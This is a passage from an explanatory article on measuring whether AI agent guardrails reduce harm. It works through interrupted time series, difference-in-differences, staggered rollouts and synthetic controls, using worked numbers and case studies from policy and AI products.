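Other evidence suggested that the crackdown had worked. Deaths in Connecticut continued to fall through 1959, and the gap between its death rate and that of four neighbouring states widened every year, which one unusually bad year cannot easily explain. Yet Rhode Island, where the rate had risen and fallen much like Connecticut's, had an even steeper drop in 1956 with no crackdown. The most powerful statistical test available gave a borderline significant result. Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had fallen steadily but that nobody could prove the crackdown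 was responsible.

### When a bad week prompts the guardrail

Companies often add guardrails in response to bad outcomes, just as Ribicoff acted in response to one. Replit, for example, began separating its databases after its agent deleted one. *AIR* (2026) describes a system designed to write or refine a guardrail rule after an agent's mistake leads to an incident.

Suppose an agent causes 20 incidents a week on average, with only chance variation. It will have a week with 30 or more about once a year. If the company adds a useless guardrail after a week with 30, the next week will have 20 on average, and incidents will seem to have fallen by a third.

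Lopez Bernal and colleagues list protection against regression to the mean as a strength of an interrupted time series, because the trend is estimated from many weeks. A long series does give that protection, but a short one can make the error worse. Suppose the agent had 20 incidents every week except week 12, when it had 30, and the company added the useless guardrail at the start of week 13.

| Basis for the expected count | Expected per week | Apparent fall |
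|---|---|---|
| Week 12 alone | 30.0 | 33% |
| Average of weeks 1–12 | 20.8 | 4% |
| Straight line through weeks 1–12 | 25.4 | 21% |
| Straight line through weeks 1–11 | 20.0 | 0% |
| Straight line through 52 weeks, the last with 30 | 20.9 | 4% |

The bad week comes at the end of the series, where it has the most effect on the line's slope. The line then projects a rise that would not have happened, and the analysis credits the guardrail with preventing it. A simple average is much closer to the truth here, although it was the worst choice in the Team example.

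Leaving out the week that prompted the guardrail is a sensible rule if the company adopts it in advance. But the bad week might reflect a real deterioration, such as a group of new customers with riskier tasks. The rate would then have stayed high without the guardrail, and leaving the week out would make a useful guardrail look less effective than it was. Several bad weeks in a row point to a real deterioration, while a single spike looks more like chance. A company that acts within days of an accident often cannot tell which it was.

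### Anything else that changed that week

The most serious objection is that, even with a long series and a well-chosen model, the level coefficient β₂ measures everything that changed the rate in week 13. Team's estimated rate ratio is 1.8 / 2.8, or about 0.64. The guardrail might have produced the whole reduction, or it might have multiplied the rate by 0.8 while a model update in the same release multiplied it by another 0.8. Both explanations predict the same counts, so more weeks of data on Team cannot separate them.

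Evaluators call this problem "history", and Linden shows how it can produce a convincing wrong answer. In July 2000, Florida stopped requiring most adult motorcyclists to wear helmets. Motorcycle deaths there had been falling since 1975, but after the repeal they jumped immediately and kept rising. Several studies attributed the increase to the repeal. But Linden found a similar jump across the states that had not repealed their helmet laws in those years. Linden also chose two states, Nevada and North Carolina, because their earlier records matched Florida's, and their records after 2000 were almost indistinguishable from Florida's as well.

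Deaths in Florida had also closely followed the number of registered motorcycles, which began to rise sharply in 2000. Comparing deaths per registered motorcycle might therefore have revealed the problem without data from other states. This comparison would not have been conclusive, because the repeal itself could have encouraged more people to ride, just as a guardrail can encourage people to give an agent more work.

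### An outcome the guardrail should not affect

One way to look for a simultaneous event is to run the same analysis on a negative-control outcome, which the event would probably change but the guardrail should not. *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2018) gives an example from in and around Birmingham, where councils dimmed street lights or switched them off for part of the night. Researchers had feared more road casualties at night, but night-time casualties on minor roads fell significantly. Daytime casualties on the same roads also fell, although the lights are off during the day. Once the model accounted for the daytime fall, there was no evidence that the lighting had any effect. Comparing Birmingham with a similar region would have missed this, because changes to local roads or to how local police recorded accidents would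 not have affected the other region.

For a guardrail that blocks database deletions, the control outcome could be how often the agent puts a password into shared code. New logging, a more careful model or an influx of new users could change both rates. Suppose password leaks also fell in week 13, to 0.8 times their projected rate. If the cause of that drop reduced deletions by the same factor, the guardrail's own rate ratio would be 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8, and its estimated effect would shrink from a 36% reduction to a 20% reduction.

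The assumption of an equal effect is doubtful, though. A model update that taught the agent not to delete databases would leave password leaks unchanged, and the estimate would attribute the update's effect to the guardrail. The guardrail might also affect the control outcome. If it ends sessions after repeated refusals, the agent has less time to leak a password, and dividing by 0.8 would remove part of the guardrail's benefit. A control outcome is therefore more useful for casting doubt on an effect than for measuring one. A large fall in password leaks would be a good reason to search the release notes, but if leaks did not change, that would rule out only events that affect both kinds of harm.

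### False dates

Analysts can also run a placebo test, in which they pretend that the guardrail arrived on an earlier date and fit the same model using only the weeks before it really arrived. If the test often produces "effects" of 36% at dates when nothing happened, the effect in week 13 is not strong evidence. Campbell and Ross similarly compared the 1956 fall in deaths with the changes in other years.

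The team's record is too short for this test to be very informative. If each false date must have at least four weeks of data on either side, only weeks 5 to 9 qualify, and the five analyses would share most of their data. A year of earlier logs would allow dozens of dates, although the analyses would still share some data.

A failed test does not prove that the guardrail was useless. In 1988, California voted to raise its cigarette tax and fund campaigns against smoking. Cigarette sales were already falling, and an analysis that Linden cites found breaks in the trend in 1983 and 1985. Sales fell along almost the same line from 1983 to 1989 as they did afterward, which suggests that the measure achieved little. But when Linden compared California with Colorado, Idaho and Montana, where earlier sales had followed a similar path, California's sales fell much further after the measure. Without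 the measure, California's trend would apparently have flattened, but the state's own record could not show this.

Passing the test is also limited evidence. It shows that large breaks are rare, so something probably did happen in week 13, but it cannot show that the guardrail caused the break.

### Switching the guardrail off

Withdrawing and then restoring the guardrail provides better evidence. If harm falls when the guardrail is introduced, returns when it is withdrawn and falls again when it is restored, any other cause would have to start and stop on the same dates to explain the pattern. Linden recommends repeated introduction and withdrawal when no comparison group exists. This requires control over who has the guardrail and when, which a company has over its own software. The obstacle is the company's reluctance to expose users to harm, as it is with random assignment.

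Guardrails are sometimes disabled by accident. Craig et al., writing about public health programmes, note that a withdrawal is easiest to evaluate when it is abrupt and complete. An outage that lets every action through meets that description, but it rarely lasts long enough to reveal the guardrail's effect. Team has about 9 destructive actions a week with the guardrail and, if R is 2.8, would have 14 without it. A one-day outage would therefore raise that day's expected count from 1.3 to 2.0, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

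A longer withdrawal can bias the estimate because users take time to return to their old habits. Those who stopped checking the agent's commands when the guardrail was introduced may not start again, particularly if nobody tells them it is off. Harm could then rise above its level before the guardrail existed, and the withdrawal would overstate how much harm the guardrail had been preventing. If the guardrail instead taught users to keep agents away from live databases, harm might stay low after the withdrawal, making an effective guardrail look useless.

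## What does a group without the guardrail add?

A comparison group shows what happened over the same weeks to users who did not get the guardrail. In the worked example, only the Team plan got the guardrail, but the company may also have updated its model or changed its logging for both Team and Enterprise. If such a change reduced recorded destructive actions on Team, it should have reduced them on Enterprise too. Difference-in-differences removes these shared effects by subtracting the change on Enterprise from the change on Team.

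### The estimate and its assumptions

Team's rate fell from 4.0 to 1.8 destructive actions per 10,000 sessions, while Enterprise's fell from 3.0 to 2.4. The estimated effect is

(1.8 − 4.0) − (2.4 − 3.0) = −1.6

To see what this assumes, let Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) be the number of destructive actions in a session without the guardrail, in weeks 1–12 and weeks 13–24. If E stands for an average, parallel trends is the assumption that

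E[Y₂(0) | Team] − E[Y₁(0) | Team] = E[Y₂(0) | Enterprise] − E[Y₁(0) | Enterprise]

The logs provide three of these four averages. The missing one, E[Y₂(0) | Team], is R, the rate Team would have had without the guardrail. Solving for it gives R = 4.0 + (2.4 − 3.0) = 3.4. Team's actual rate of 1.8 is 1.6 (47%) lower.

The two groups don't need to start at the same rate. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the groups can differ in any way that affects the outcome equally in both periods. For example, Team's customers might be smaller companies with worse backups. The estimate is biased when the reason for choosing a group also affects its trend. If the company gave Team the guardrail after an unusually bad month, subtracting Enterprise's change would not remove Team's regression to the mean.

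Comparing Team with only those Enterprise customers whose earlier rate matched its 4.0 can make the estimate worse, a problem for which Roth and colleagues cite work by Daw and Hatfield. Enterprise customers average 3.0, so those at 4.0 would tend to regress towards 3.0. Subtracting that drop from Team's would make the guardrail look less effective than it was.

The method also assumes that the guardrail had no effect before it was introduced. If users heard in week 10 that it was coming and saved their riskiest jobs for week 13, Team's earlier rate would be too low and its later rate too high, and the estimate would again be too small. Finally, the method assumes that the guardrail doesn't affect Enterprise, which is doubtful when agents in the two groups share files and tools.

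### Differences or ratios?

The calculation above assumes that Team's rate would have fallen by 0.6 because Enterprise's did. But Enterprise's rate also fell by a fifth. If Team's would have fallen by a fifth, R is 3.2, and the natural measure is a ratio of rate ratios:

(1.8 / 4.0) / (2.4 / 3.0) = 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56

That is a fall of 44%, or 1.4 per 10,000 sessions. The two assumptions usually can't both be true. If Team's earlier rate is a, and Enterprise's rate goes from c to d, then subtraction gives R = a + d − c and division gives R = ad/c. The gap between them is

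(d − c)(1 − a/c)

Subtraction and division give the same estimate only if Enterprise's rate did not change or both plans started at the same rate. In the example the estimates differ by just 0.2, but the difference can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. If Enterprise's rate had fallen to 1.0, subtraction would show that the guardrail reduced harm by 10%, while division would show that it increased harm by 35%.

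Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove a general version of this result in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* Parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if one part of the population is as good as randomly assigned and the outcomes of the rest would not have changed over time. Analysts could claim this in few guardrail studies, so they need a reason to prefer one scale.

The choice between ratios and subtraction should depend on what else was changing. A model update that makes the agent avoid one destructive action in five would remove 0.8 per 10,000 sessions from Team and 0.6 from Enterprise, which favours ratios because the proportion is the same on both plans. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) makes a similar argument about the time firms take to resolve security incidents. If harder threats raise one firm's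 average from 10 to 12, they should raise another's from 100 to 120, not to 102. Subtraction makes more sense if the other cause adds the same number of incidents per 10,000 sessions on every plan, as would a fault in a shared tool that destroys data in 1 session in 20,000.

For counts of rare harm, ratios are usually the better starting point. Subtraction can even predict a negative rate: a plan that began at 0.5 per 10,000 could not have fallen by 0.6. Analysts can estimate the ratio with a Poisson regression:

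log(expected events) = log(sessions) + plan effect + period effect + β × guardrail

Here the guardrail term is 1 for Team from week 13 and 0 otherwise, and e^β is the ratio of rate ratios, 0.56. The model can use weeks with no incidents, which an analyst taking the logarithm of each weekly rate would have to drop or alter.

### When the groups were already diverging

In weeks 1 to 12, Team's rate fell by 0.1 a week and Enterprise's by 0.05, so the gap between them narrowed by 0.05 a week. At that pace, it would have narrowed by 0.6 (12 × 0.05) between the two periods even without the guardrail. The difference-in-differences estimate of −1.6 includes that 0.6 in the guardrail's effect. If we instead assume that each plan's own trend would have continued, the estimate is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1.0.

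| Assumption about Team without the guardrail | R | Estimated effect | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by the same amount as Enterprise | 3.4 | −1.6 | 47% |
| Falls by the same percentage as Enterprise | 3.2 | −1.4 | 44% |
| Each plan continues its own straight line | 2.8 | −1.0 | 36% |

The last row gives the same estimate as Team's history alone, because Enterprise's later rate of 2.4 is exactly on its own trend. Enterprise still adds evidence that nothing else affected both plans in week 13. If its rate had been 2.0, which is 0.4 below its trend, the same calculation would have reduced the guardrail's estimated effect from 1.0 to 0.6.

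Giving each group its own trend makes the estimate less precise. Any error in the estimated slopes is multiplied by 12, and with about 35 destructive actions a week across the two plans, chance alone makes the −1.0 roughly three times as uncertain as the −1.6. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, add that it is hard to use these models to distinguish a slowly growing effect from groups that were drifting apart anyway. The models work best when the outcome jumps as soon as the change takes effect, as it should with a guardrail that blocks commands.

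### Why a clean pre-trend test is weak evidence

Analysts usually check parallel trends with an event-study plot, which shows the gap between the groups in each week minus the gap in the last week before the guardrail. If the trends were parallel, the earlier points should be near zero. With chance variation smoothed out, the plot for Team and Enterprise would start at 0.55 in week 1 and slope down to zero in week 12. The weeks after the guardrail would average −1.3.

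The plot also shows how an effect changes over time. Abadie and colleagues study American states that began to let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. On average, the laws appeared to reduce divorces by 0.22 per 1,000 people a year, though this could have been due to chance. The event study showed divorces rising by about 0.3 for seven years and later falling to about 0.4 below where they would have been without the laws. A guardrail that users gradually learn to evade could produce a similarly misleading average.

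However, the plot is a weak test of parallel trends when events are rare. In the example, chance typically moves the weekly gap between the plans by about 1.2 per 10,000 sessions, which would hide a slope of 0.05 a week. A standard test for a difference in slope would detect it only about 8% of the time. The test would detect a slope of about 0.19 a week only half the time, yet a slope that size would shift the estimate by 2.3, more than the estimated effect itself.

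Published research has the same problem. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) reanalysed 12 papers from three leading economics journals and calculated how much bias could come from a steady divergence that the usual check would miss half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the effect the paper reported, and a 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

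Keeping only the datasets that pass the test can also make the bias worse. When two groups are diverging, the datasets that pass are the ones in which chance hid the divergence. Often the last week before the change was unusual, and this distorts every later estimate because they all use that week as their baseline. In most of the papers Roth examined, the bias was larger among simulated datasets that passed than among all simulated datasets.

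The test is still useful. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports simulations in which the treatment did nothing but the groups were diverging. The false positive rate was 72% overall and 25% among datasets that passed the test, which is still five times the 5% that researchers expect. Abadie and colleagues likewise conclude that testing is usually worthwhile, because it screens out enough badly biased studies to make up for the distortion. They also warn against checking each earlier period separately. With 14 periods, that approach found a divergence in 43% of simulated studies that had none.

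*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) offers an alternative, a set of tests that a study passes only if its data show that any difference in trends was negligible. The results for a well-known study of policing and car theft suggested that its findings might reflect differences in trends that ordinary tests could not detect. A comparison of Team and Enterprise would fail too, because 12 weeks of rare events can't rule out a divergence big enough to explain the whole estimate.

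Two groups can follow parallel trends before a guardrail is introduced and still diverge later for unrelated reasons. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang: boys and girls grow at a similar pace until about age 13, when boys pull ahead, so a comparison of their growth before and after that age could wrongly credit bar mitzvahs with making boys taller. A new feature that reached only Team in week 13 might distort a guardrail estimate in the same way.

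### How wrong could parallel trends be?

Analysts can instead ask how large a departure from parallel trends would alter their conclusion. Roth and colleagues describe a method by Rambachan and Roth that assumes the departure after the change was at most M times the largest departure before it. The analyst then reports the range of possible effects for several values of M.

Before the guardrail, the gap between the plans in the smoothed example closed by 0.05 a week. Weeks 13 to 24 are on average 6.5 weeks after week 12, so a drift at that speed, in either direction, would move the week 12 estimate of −1.3 by about 0.3. The effect lies between −1.65 and −1.0 for M = 1, and between −2.0 and −0.7 for M = 2. The range reaches zero when M is just over 4, so a sceptic who thinks the guardrail did nothing would have to believe that the plans converged more than four times as fast after week 13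 as before it.

Those ranges don't include random variation. The full method accounts for uncertainty about the earlier trends, and with so few incidents its intervals would include zero even at M = 1. Reporting those intervals is discouraging, but more honest than reporting that the plans passed a pre-trend test.

Analysts can also bound the effect with a second comparison group. Suppose the company also has a Free plan with no guardrail, and its rate fell by 1.5. If analysts have reason to think that Team's rate would have fallen by between 0.6 (Enterprise's fall) and 1.5 (Free's fall) without the guardrail, the guardrail's effect is between −1.6 and −0.7.

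### Rollouts in stages

In a staggered rollout, different groups get the guardrail on different dates. Analysts have traditionally used a two-way fixed effects regression, which estimates a level for each group, a shared change for each period, and a single effect for the guardrail. With two groups and two periods, the estimated effect equals the difference-in-differences estimate, but with several start dates it can have the wrong sign.

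This example adapts one from Abadie and colleagues. Without a guardrail, both groups would have 6 harmful actions per 10,000 sessions every month. The guardrail prevents 1 of them in its first month and 4 in its second, after administrators have tuned its rules. The early group gets the guardrail in month 2 and the late group in month 3.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 6 | 5 | 2 |
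| Late group | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The guardrail reduced harm in every month it was on, by an average of 2, but the regression estimate is an *increase* of 0.5. From month 1 to month 2, the early group's rate falls by 1 and the late group's doesn't change, which correctly gives −1. From month 2 to month 3, the regression uses the early group as the comparison because its guardrail was on in both months. The late group's rate falls by 1 and the early group's falls by 3, which gives −1 − (−3) = +2. The regression averages −1 and +2 to get +0.5.

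Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression is always a weighted average of such two-group comparisons, some of which use already-treated groups as if they were untreated. Roth and colleagues call these "forbidden comparisons". They don't bias the estimate if the guardrail's effect is the same for everyone and never changes, but that is rarely true, because companies adjust their rules and users adapt.

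Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group and month. They compare a group's change since the month before it got the guardrail with the change over the same period in groups that still don't have it. In the example, this gives −1 for the early group in month 2. The method can't estimate an effect for month 3, because by then every group has the guardrail. If a third group had stayed at 6 without the guardrail, the method would correctly give −4 for the early group and −1 for the late group in month 3. The analyst can then average these effects with weights chosen in advance, such as each group's number of sessions.

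How much this matters varies. For the divorce laws, the single regression estimate (−0.22) was close to the average of the event-study effects (−0.28), probably in part because many states never changed their law. A company that eventually gives the guardrail to everyone has no such untreated group.

### A rollout by country

Change.org, a petition site, staggered the launch of an AI writing tool. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* uses Australia as the comparison group. It leaves out the 26 weeks before the October launch, when the company was testing the tool on some users, because the researchers could not tell who had it.

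The study measures the effect of the tool's availability. The researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people with access. Median petition length rose by 54 words, or 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47 to 60 words. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the tool could have had no effect on that share or noticeably lowered it.

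The researchers had also planned to study how many people wrote petitions. Those numbers had followed different trends in Australia and the other countries before the launch, so the researchers abandoned difference-in-differences for that outcome and forecast it from earlier data instead. A company could likewise find that, before the guardrail, one kind of harm had been moving in parallel across plans and another had not.

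The main strength of the design is that Change.org set the dates of access, so petition writers could not choose access because they expected the tool to help. Its main weakness is that it uses a single country to estimate what would have happened without the tool. For example, Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023. If the referendum changed the petitions Australians wrote, the analysis would attribute the difference to the tool. Adding New Zealand and India gave similar results, which makes such an error less likely, but four or six countries are still few for judging how much of the difference could be due to chance.

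### Customers who choose the guardrail

The comparison is less convincing when customers choose whether to turn on the guardrail. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between customers who turn it on and those who don't, but customers also have reasons for turning it on when they do. One might turn it on after its agent deletes a database, when the agent's incident rate was likely to fall anyway. Another might turn it on because it is about to give its agent access to live systems, so the incident rate was about to rise.

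Bono and colleagues at Microsoft faced this problem with Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for analysts who investigate security alerts. They compared 89 organisations that had adopted it with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. To find similar organisations, they used industry, country, Microsoft licences and other characteristics to estimate each organisation's probability of adopting, then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose probability was closest.

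By the third month after adopting Copilot, organisations were resolving incidents 30% faster than the comparison group's trend implied. The evidence is thin, because this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and the estimates for the first two months, 3% slower and 13% faster, were not distinguishable from chance. The delay could mean that analysts needed time to learn the tool. But as Bono and colleagues acknowledge, an organisation might adopt Copilot because its security team had just received a bigger budget, and new staff and training would also speed up its work. They also expect that the organisations that buy Copilot are those that would benefit most from it, so the 30% figure would overstate the benefit for others even if Copilot caused the whole improvement.

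The study counted only adopters that had used Copilot at least 200 times. Changing the threshold to 100 or 400 barely altered the estimate, but any such rule favours organisations that kept using the product because it helped. A similar rule for a guardrail would leave out every customer who found it annoying and turned it off.

Data filters can matter even more. A follow-up paper, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), found that adopters became 68% less likely to reopen an incident they had marked as resolved. That analysis excluded organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. With them included, the reduction was 19% and could have been due to chance.

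For an optional guardrail, it is safer to compare all customers who were offered it with all who were not, regardless of who turned it on. This measures the effect of offering the guardrail, and customers' choices about whether to use it can't distort the result. However, the effect is smaller and so harder to detect. If a fifth of customers turn on a guardrail that halves their harm, and they started with the same rate of harm as everyone else, harm across the whole group falls by only 10%.

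If every customer received the same offer, analysts can at least compare customers of similar size, industry and past use of the agent. They should measure these characteristics before the guardrail is introduced. Adjusting for something the guardrail can change, such as session length, could hide part of its effect or create a false one.

### When the guardrail reaches the comparison group

A developer on Team and a colleague on Enterprise might share a code repository, or their agents might read the same stored notes from earlier sessions. If the guardrail stops a Team agent from corrupting a shared script, an Enterprise agent can't run the corrupted version. A refusal that a Team agent records in shared memory could also lead other agents to leave a database alone.

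Spillovers like these reduce harm in the comparison group, which makes the guardrail look less effective. If the guardrail caused half of Enterprise's 0.6 fall, only 0.3 was unrelated to it, and the estimated effect on Team should be −2.2 + 0.3 = −1.9 instead of −1.6.

The opposite error, overstating the guardrail's effect, can occur when harm moves elsewhere. Users who are repeatedly refused on Team might switch to an Enterprise account to finish the same jobs. If this moves 1 destructive action per 10,000 sessions from Team to Enterprise, and the plans have equal numbers of sessions, total harm stays the same. But Team's rate falls by 1 and Enterprise's rises by 1, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of 2 per 10,000 sessions. People who deliberately misuse an agent may also move to another company's product, and these logs won't record the harm they do there.

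Putting every agent in an organisation on the same side of the comparison prevents most spillovers through shared files and memory. If some organisations are already split between plans, analysts can separate Enterprise sessions in organisations that also use Team from those in organisations that don't. If harm fell only in the Enterprise sessions of mixed organisations, the guardrail probably affected those sessions too, and the other Enterprise sessions make a better comparison group.

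## When can a weighted mix of other agents stand in for the missing comparison?

Enterprise was not a close match for Team, because its rate started lower and was falling half as fast. A company with several products may be able to combine them into a better comparison, called a synthetic control. The untreated units available for this are called the donor pool.

### How the weights work

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, developed the method for laws and programmes that affect one large unit, such as a state. With J donors, the estimate of R in any week is

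R = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_J Y_J

where each Y is a donor's rate that week and each w is its weight. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. A computer searches for the weights that bring the mix closest to the treated unit before the change, in its earlier outcomes and in other characteristics that predict the outcome. The weights then stay fixed, and any later gap between the treated unit and the mix is the estimated effect.

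Suppose the company also has a Student plan without the guardrail. Its rate was 6.0 destructive actions per 10,000 sessions in weeks 1 to 12 and 5.4 in weeks 13 to 24, while Enterprise's went from 3.0 to 2.4. To match Team's earlier rate of 4.0, Enterprise needs a weight of 2/3 and Student a weight of 1/3:

(2/3 × 3.0) + (1/3 × 6.0) = 4.0

Applying the same weights to the later rates gives

(2/3 × 2.4) + (1/3 × 5.4) = 3.4

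Team's actual rate was 1.8, so the estimated effect is −1.6, a fall of 47%.

Difference-in-differences gave the same answer because both donors fell by 0.6. If each had fallen by a fifth, to 2.4 and 4.8, the mix would have fallen to 3.2, matching the answer from ratios. Because the mix starts at Team's own level, analysts don't have to choose between subtraction and ratios.

The limits on the weights keep the estimate within the range of the donors' rates. If Team had started at 7.0, no mix of 3.0 and 6.0 could have matched it. A regression could match it by giving Enterprise a weight of −1/3 and Student a weight of 4/3, but it would be extrapolating beyond the donors' rates. Abadie and colleagues advise against using a synthetic control when the match is poor. The match will often be poor when a company gives a guardrail to its riskiest product first.

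### Why the match must cover the whole earlier path

Many mixes have the same average as Team but change differently over time. Enterprise and Student were both falling by 0.05 a week, so their mix was too, while Team was falling by 0.1. With the same average but a slower fall, the mix was below Team in week 1 and above it by week 12. We can add a Partner plan, sold through another company, which averaged 4.0 but was falling by 0.15 a week.

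| Plan | Average rate, weeks 1–12 | Fall per week | Weight | Average rate, weeks 13–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 3.0 | 0.05 | 1/3 | 2.4 |
| Student | 6.0 | 0.05 | 1/6 | 5.4 |
| Partner | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1/2 | 2.2 |
| Weighted mix | 4.0 | 0.10 | | 2.8 |
| Team | 4.0 | 0.10 | | 1.8 |

Partner alone matches Team's average and would give an effect of −0.4. The first mix also matches that average and gives −1.6. Only the three-plan mix follows Team's path from week 1 to week 12, and it gives −1.0.

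Extending Team's own trend also gave −1.0, but that assumes the decline would have continued. The donors provide evidence on whether it would have. If Partner had levelled off at its week 12 rate of about 3.2, the mix would have averaged 3.3 in the later weeks, and the estimated effect would have been −1.5.

Abadie and colleagues justify the method with a model of the outcome without treatment. Leaving out the characteristics that analysts can observe, it is

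rate of plan j in week t = δₜ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Here δₜ is a change that affects every plan equally, and εⱼₜ is chance variation. The middle term covers unrecorded influences. For example, μⱼ might be how much of a plan's work touches live databases, and λₜ how dangerous such work is in week t. Difference-in-differences requires λ to stay constant, which gives parallel trends. A synthetic control allows λ to vary if the mix has the same μ as Team.

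If λ has risen and fallen over a long period and the mix has followed Team throughout, the two probably have a similar μ, though nobody can check μ directly. A match on one average, or over a few weeks when λ barely changed, is much weaker evidence.

### California's tobacco programme

The standard example is the tobacco programme that California's voters approved in 1988, which Linden also reanalysed. Abadie and colleagues had 19 years of earlier cigarette sales data. The average of the other states was a poor comparison because it was 114 packs per person in 1988, while California's figure was 90. A weighted mix of Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%) averaged 92 packs that year and had followed California closely since 1970.

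After 1988, California's cigarette sales fell well below those of the weighted mix. The gap averaged almost 20 packs per person per year through 2000, a reduction of about 25%, and reached 26 packs in the final year.

### Which parts of a company's logs can be donors

Other products built on the same model are natural donors for a guardrail study, because changes to the model affect them too. If the company launches the guardrail in one country first, the remaining countries can be donors. Customer accounts are far more numerous, but most have too few incidents to show a trend. If the guardrail covers only database work, the donors could be other task categories on the same plan, such as web development and data analysis. Whatever the units, analysts should compare rates, because a weighted average of raw counts would mostly reflect the size of each donor.

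The donor pool must exclude agents that received the same guardrail or a similar one. Abadie and colleagues dropped four states that had introduced large tobacco programmes of their own and seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents. An earlier study had compared California with the rest of the country and estimated a reduction of 14 packs by 1997, compared with 24 from the synthetic control. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of the difference to states that had copied California. In a company, it may be hard to spot similar measures, such as an administrator's own deny rules or a safety instruction that another product team added in the same month.

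A product that runs a different model is also a poor donor. If Team's model improved in week 13 and the donor's did not, the donor can't show how the improvement would have affected Team. A donor with a large shock of its own, such as an outage or a big new customer, is a poor choice too.

Analysts should exclude products that people are likely to turn to when the guardrail refuses them, because displaced harm exaggerates the effect here as it does in difference-in-differences. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes a difficulty with this, which is that the units most exposed to the same outside events as the treated unit are often the ones its treatment spills over to. Most donors get a weight of zero, so analysts can at least examine the few that matter and work out which way a spillover would bias the estimate.

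### Testing the method on the donors

With only one treated unit, ordinary standard errors don't show whether the mix would have kept tracking Team. Abadie and colleagues use a placebo test instead. They pretend each donor in turn received the treatment, build a synthetic control for it from the other units, and measure how large an effect appears where there should be none.

Some donors are hard to match even before the change. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other donor state, so no mix could reproduce its record. Analysts therefore calculate a ratio for each unit, r, by dividing the typical gap between the unit and its mix after the change by the typical gap before it. The p-value is the share of all units whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's:

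p = (number of units with r at least as large as Team's) / (J + 1)

California had the largest ratio of the 39 states, so p was 1/39, or 0.026.

Team always counts as one of the units in the numerator, so p cannot be lower than 1/(J + 1). With the three donors in the example, the lowest possible value is 0.25, even if the guardrail eliminated harm. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 19 donors, and with exactly 19, Team's ratio must be larger than all of theirs. Few companies have 19 comparable products, although they may have 19 countries or groups of accounts. Dropping donors that are hard to match raises the lowest possible p-value. When Abadie and colleagues kept only the 19 states that the method could match nearly as well as California, it was 0.05.

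Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, propose a test that avoids the floor on the p-value by leaving out two units at a time, which produces many more comparisons from the same data. For California the gain was small, with a p-value of 0.024. In simulations with 30 states and a threshold of 0.02, where the ordinary test can never find an effect, the new test detected large effects and kept false alarms below 2%. The proven limit on its false alarm rate is looser, at 1 in 30.

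Both tests assume that every unit was equally likely to receive the treatment. Lei and Sudijono calculate that the California result might no longer be significant at 0.05 if the states' chances of treatment differed from equal by a factor of more than about 1.4. When a company adds a guardrail to a product because that product has a bad record, the products' chances of getting the guardrail are probably much less equal than that.

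### When the mix matches noise

A close match can also happen by chance. Abadie warns that this risk grows when the outcome is noisy, the record from before the guardrail is short or the donor pool is large, and logs of rare harm can easily have all three problems.

If the donors are 200 small customer accounts with lower true rates than Team's, the search will give the weight to accounts whose rates happened to be high during the 12 weeks. Those rates then fall back toward their true levels, which makes the guardrail look less effective than it was. The same bias arises when analysts pick only the Enterprise customers that match Team's earlier rate.

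Combining small accounts by industry or region reduces both the noise and the number of donors. Counting incidents over longer periods also reduces noise, but 12 weeks of logs contain only three four-week totals, which are easy to match by chance. A longer record works better, as long as the agent and the logging stayed comparable.

Analysts can test a mix by setting aside part of the earlier record, choosing the weights from the rest, and checking how well the mix matches the part set aside. Abadie does this with a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected incomes in West Germany. The weights were chosen as if reunification had happened in 1980, and the mix of other countries still followed West German income per person through the 1980s, separating from it only around 1990. For Team, analysts could choose the weights from weeks 1 to 8 and check them on weeks 9 to 12. The check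 would catch only large errors, because those four weeks would contain about 70 destructive actions and chance alone would typically move Team's average by about 12%.

A good match doesn't settle which version of the analysis to believe. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) reports simulations in which the closeness of the match before the intervention was a poor guide for choosing between versions. The paper also shows how much apparently trivial choices can matter. For example, the usual software for R and Stata, two statistics programs, uses different default methods to determine which characteristics are most important to match.

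One of their examples is especially relevant to task mix. The shares of coding, data analysis and other tasks add up to 100%, so analysts often leave one category out as redundant. That choice doesn't affect the predictions in a regression, but in their synthetic control example it raised the importance given to an unrelated characteristic from 25% to 46%.

The weights depend only on data from before the change. As Abadie points out, analysts can therefore calculate and publish them before the change takes effect, which prevents anyone from choosing the mix that gives the most flattering result.

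### Methods that tolerate an imperfect match

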